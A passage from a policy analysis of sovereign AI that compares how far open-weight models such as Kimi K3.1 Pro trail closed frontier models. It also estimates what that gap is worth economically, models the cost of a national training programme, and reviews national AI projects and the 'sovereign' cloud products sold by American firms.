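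Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June under the American order. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after Mythos 5 launched. So if Washington had permanently cut off a state's access to Mythos 5, that state would have had a rough substitute by November, at least for the kind of work these tests cover. But by then Anthropic was about to release Mythos 5.2, which would have put the state behind again.

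### General work and the models of November 2026

The lag is shorter on tests of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

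By this measure, a government that refuses Chinese models on security grounds gives up about three months of progress. It could still protect itself against Washington with a stored copy of Ergo.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a stored model doesn't improve. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes the weights of a better model. If nobody did so for another year, a state relying on its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind.

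Other measurements of general ability broadly agree. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different Artificial Analysis index. But open models lag further in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts them about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

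| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Artificial Analysis index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 |
| General ability (Artificial Analysis index) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | December 2026 |
| General ability (Epoch AI index) | Average of the leaders | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Furniture assembly | The leaders | about 7 months | September 2026 |
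| Separate cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | July 2026 |
| Cyber ability overall | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 months | December 2026 |

The shorter figures may slightly understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can prepare for well-known public tests, which are unlikely to resemble a ministry's own work. All the figures also compare open models only with closed ones that the public or selected customers can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A producer state may learn what those private models can do, as the American government did with the weaknesses in encryption, so the gap between it and a dependent state is probably wider than any of these figures.

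A lag in months also shows little about which jobs the weaker model would fail at. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software, tries to work this out in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using data from METR. METR, an AI testing organisation, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was about 12 hours.

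Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one should be able to handle tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla's conclusion that "either model does the job" for tasks under eight hours is too generous, because a tax office can't use a model that fails half the time. But the general pattern is plausible, and it fits the British finding that open models fall further behind in long attacks than in short exercises. Most office work, such as drafting a letter or summarising a file, takes a person minutes or hours, so the gap there is small. A ministry that lets a model work alone for days on its software would notice the gap much more.

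Mozilla also finds that the length is doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But trends drawn from a few models often change, and the December cyber results show the gap holding steady.

### What the difference is worth

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that this number came from a 2023 report Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. The government's own model gives a much lower range of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion. Narayan called these estimates "hugely uncertain".

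Narayan did not formally withdraw the higher figure, and Public First had offered it as what AI could create "under the right conditions", so the £280 billion difference is not clearly a cut. The newer estimate is still the better guide because the government explained its reasoning. It expects AI adoption and investment in data to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth.

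Both figures compare a country that uses AI with one that doesn't, so neither measures what Britain would lose if a foreign supplier withdrew its best models. Britain would move to the next best ones and keep most of the benefit. The government's estimate also includes gains from investing in data, some of which would survive even if every AI model disappeared.

A rough calculation shows that access to the frontier is worth much less than access to AI as a whole. Suppose that the yearly benefit of AI to Britain depends only on how good the available models are, and that it grows evenly from nothing at the start of 2026 to £120 billion at the end of 2030, or by £24 billion each year. If Britain accepted Chinese models and was always three months behind the frontier, it would get £6 billion a year less than at the frontier, which is 5 per cent of the 2030 total. If it refused them and was always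 six months behind, it would get £12 billion a year less, or 10 per cent.

Even £6 billion may be too high for ordinary work. Organisations take time to learn how to use a new model, so many would get little from the latest one in its first three months. The open models are also cheaper to use, and for a job that either model does reliably, the frontier model adds no value and can cost much more. In its July tests, AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a ministry running its own machines would have different costs.

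The calculation leaves out a more serious problem, a possible shortage of computers to run the models. A fallback that a government runs for its own officials can't serve every bank, hospital and software company in the country. If they all lost their American models in the same week, even good open models would hardly help those that had nowhere to run them. For the first few months, the loss to the economy would depend mostly on how much spare computing power the country could find.

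Customers' spending on closed models is another clue to the value of the gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Customers who keep paying for the closed models evidently think they are worth the money. Part of that value is better performance on hard tasks, and part is convenience, support or habit. A state can't easily separate these, but the closed developers' large revenue is a reason to think the gap has some value.

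The gap could matter most in cyber defence, where a five-month delay might let an attacker find a flaw first. How much it matters depends on the attacker. Criminals who rely on downloaded models have nothing better than the fallback model a state can run itself, but they can still do a lot of damage with it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed.

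The best defence against that kind of attack is to install fixes faster, which doesn't require a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, and suspect that frontier models are already finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A ministry that already has many known flaws to repair would gain little from a model that finds more. A well-run ministry facing a hostile intelligence service that has a frontier model would lose much more by going without one, and no national estimate of AI's benefits would include that loss.

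### Why a state can afford last year's model

The cost of training a frontier model rises every year, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. Woodward and Rogoyski say frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, a range around the estimate of 2.4 for training runs since 2016. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, so the amount needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

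Rising training costs and better methods both help a state that is content to stay a year behind the frontier. This year's best model cost 2.4 times as much to train as last year's, and better methods have since cut the cost of matching last year's model by a factor of 2.8. Matching last year's frontier therefore costs about one-seventh as much as matching today's, or between one-sixth and one-tenth using the wider range for cost growth.

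The same reasoning gives a formula for how far behind a state will be. Let C be the cost of a frontier training run today, B the state's budget, g the yearly growth in the frontier's cost and h the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed ability. The lag in years is

L = ln(C/B) / ln(gh)

A state that can spend a tenth of what the leader spends is about 14 months behind. To stay there, it has to increase its budget by a factor of 2.4 every year. If its budget stays the same, it falls further behind, although each model it trains is better than the last:

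| Years from now | Cost of a frontier run (today = 100) | The state's budget | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 14 months |
| 1 | 240 | 10 | 20 months |
| 3 | 1,380 | 10 | 31 months |
| 5 | 7,960 | 10 | 42 months |

The formula is a simplification. It counts only the final training run and leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Computing power also gets cheaper, which would shorten the lag, but the leading companies keep their best methods secret, which would lengthen it. The cost of a frontier training run also can't keep growing by a factor of 2.4 indefinitely, because eventually no investor will pay for the next one.

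China's record suggests that a skilled team can do better than the formula predicts. By the formula, a lag of 93 days requires about 60 per cent of the leader's spending. Moonshot probably spent far less, since Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Supporters of national programmes can reasonably cite this as evidence that talent makes up for a shortage of money and chips. But some Chinese developers allegedly relied on distilling American models, which is getting harder, so a newcomer in 2027 might not manage the same.

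### What national programmes have bought

Most national programmes aren't trying to reach the frontier. Of the 184 projects in CNAS's sovereign AI index, 59 per cent provide infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 per cent develop or adapt models, and 9 per cent collect data. A few projects count in more than one category. Two out of five countries in the index back only one project.

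The money is much more concentrated than the projects. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

These totals are a poor guide to what anyone has built. CNAS warns that they combine early announcements, signed contracts and money already spent. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, for example, has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That comes to almost $900,000 per chip, while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate $30,000 to $50,000 per chip for a large cluster. Most of the budget must therefore pay for something other than the computers.

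The five programmes that people cite most often have bought quite different things:

| | Money | What it has produced | What is still foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | One of the two largest disclosed spenders | A working government cloud in Abu Dhabi, and models including one based on China's Qwen | Oracle operates the cloud and Nvidia supplies the chips |
| Japan | The other of the two largest | Mainly known in the index for infrastructure, such as an economy ministry cloud programme | American-designed chips |
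| South Korea | A $75 billion plan, with the public share of its main model undisclosed | A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights | Nvidia chips for training |
| India | 11 projects, more than any other country | The Sarvam and Param2 models, and a large computing cluster | Imported chips |
| European Union | Many separate budgets, including $97 million for a Spanish health centre and €25 million for a French machine | Shared supercomputers, and Mistral's models, which other countries also adapt | American chips and servers in the French machine |

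South Korea's A.X K1 is the clearest case of a state-backed model trained from scratch. A group led by the telecommunications company SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion fragments of text, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for 73 days, and published the weights. The training took between 1.8 million and 2.7 million hours of chip time, which a cluster of 100,000 similar chips could in principle provide in about a day. So a medium-sized country can train a large model within months, but the leading developers can do far more training in the same time.

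There are now 21 such projects, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS judges that all of them "lag far behind the frontier". About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, though the number of weights doesn't measure quality. The index lists budgets, partners and technical details but not test scores, so readers can't use it to tell whether South Korea got more for its money than India did.

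Some of the weaker models are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino further trained Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the resulting model translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama Scout was not a frontier model, so this result doesn't measure the gap between Apertus and Claude or ChatGPT. But the canton only needed a model that translated well and that it could run without sending the documents to anyone.

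Other governments are focusing on fields where foreign developers lack good data. South Korea has a project for a shipbuilding model and Taiwan has one for finance. A country with the world's best shipbuilding records might build a better tool for its shipyards than any general-purpose foreign model, without spending what frontier training costs.

Most governments that want a model adapt somebody else's. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama family. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 and now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Thailand and Uganda.

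The foreign share of the work is falling slowly. The proportion of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the April and August editions of the index. About half of the projects added since January have none, though some may not have named their partners. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of all infrastructure projects, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such project outside China that uses no American technology.

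Kazakhstan has its own national model and supercomputer, but it needed Chinese help to build the model and American permission to buy the supercomputer. The Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical help with the model, AlemLLM, which was reportedly built on a Chinese model that isn't public. American export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed the supercomputer, the country's first, according to Stanford HAI.

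### Sovereign products from foreign companies

A state that doesn't want to organise any of this itself can buy a product marketed as "sovereign". Stanford HAI examined such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they often change how a customer depends on these companies without ending the dependence.

Nvidia sells "AI factories", data centres that come as a complete package of chips, networking and software. Some can be running within 90 days. A local telecommunications company, such as Telconet in Ecuador or Ooredoo in Qatar, often operates the data centre, so the data stays in the country. Researchers found Nvidia-backed AI factories in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

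The large American cloud companies sell several kinds of sovereign cloud. In the simplest, the American company runs everything but adds technical limits on where data goes and who can read it. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. In another, a local company runs the service using the American company's technology, as in France's "trusted clouds". Amazon has built a cloud for Europe that is isolated from the rest of its network.

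Microsoft and Amazon also promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Stanford HAI reads these promises as an admission that American law still reaches the service. That seems right, because a company would have no reason to promise to contest an order that nobody could give. The promise to go to court has some value, since a case takes time and the publicity might make the US government hesitate. But Anthropic shut its models down on the same evening as the June order, and compensation would not keep a hospital running if it lost a service it depended on.

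OpenAI's programme for other countries lets them host and customise its models locally. This might protect a government's questions better than the ordinary service does, but the model still belongs to OpenAI.

| Product | What the customer gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory | Machines in the country, usually with a local operator | New chips, repairs and software from Nvidia |
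| American-run sovereign cloud | Local storage, and encryption that the customer controls | The American company's willingness and legal freedom to continue |
| Locally run cloud on American technology | A local operator that the state can give orders to | Updates from the American company |
| OpenAI's country programme | Local hosting and some customisation | OpenAI for the model and its replacements |

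Changing how a state depends on foreign suppliers can still be worth the money, even if the dependence remains. A government that moves from a hosted American model to an open-weight model in an Nvidia data centre replaces a supplier that could stop its service in an evening with one that can mainly refuse to sell it more chips. Moving its files to an American-run sovereign cloud while keeping the same hosted model would improve its privacy but leave it hardly safer from a cut-off. Governments could call either arrangement sovereign AI, so an official comparing them should ask which foreign decision would stop the service, and how soon.

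Smaller companies outside the United States sell similar products, but most also build on American chips, clouds or models. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, the institute's director and a co-author of the study, said governments that fund start-ups directly can become more independent. He also compared changing cloud providers to changing cable companies, except that a country would have to move its entire AI infrastructure. Because switching is so difficult, states have good reason to insist on open-weight models and common technical standards in the first contract, while the supplier is still competing for the business.

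### Whether to pay for a national model

The case against building a general-purpose national model is very strong while companies continue to publish good open ones. A state can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the frontier, or Ergo, which is about six. If it spent a tenth of the leader's budget on its own model, it would be about 14 months behind by the formula, and would have paid more for a worse model. Existing national models are further behind than CNAS would call competitive. Either way, the state would need machines to run the model, and those are what most of the projects in the index are buying.

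Supporters of national models can reply that the free releases may end, since Beijing is considering limits on them. Woodward and Rogoyski point to a commercial risk with closed models, because most frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than companies in most other industries could. A state that can train models has some protection against both risks.

The formula gives an estimate of how soon the state would need that protection. If open releases stopped today and the frontier kept advancing, the state's stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall another month behind every month. If the state spent a constant tenth of today's frontier cost on each new model, its own models would fall behind more slowly, because better methods would keep improving what it could train for the same money. On the formula's assumptions, its own models would overtake the stored copy after about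 21 months, when both were roughly two years behind the frontier.

So a state doesn't have to train a large general model now to have one when it needs it. If it already had the people and the chips, it could wait until the releases stopped and still have more than a year to prepare. Both take years to acquire, and a team that has never trained a model is unlikely to succeed at its first large attempt. This favours programmes like Switzerland's, which train a modest model, use it for real work and keep the team together, over ones that announce a rival to ChatGPT. A small training programme also costs so little that a government wouldn't lose much if it misjudged what China will do.
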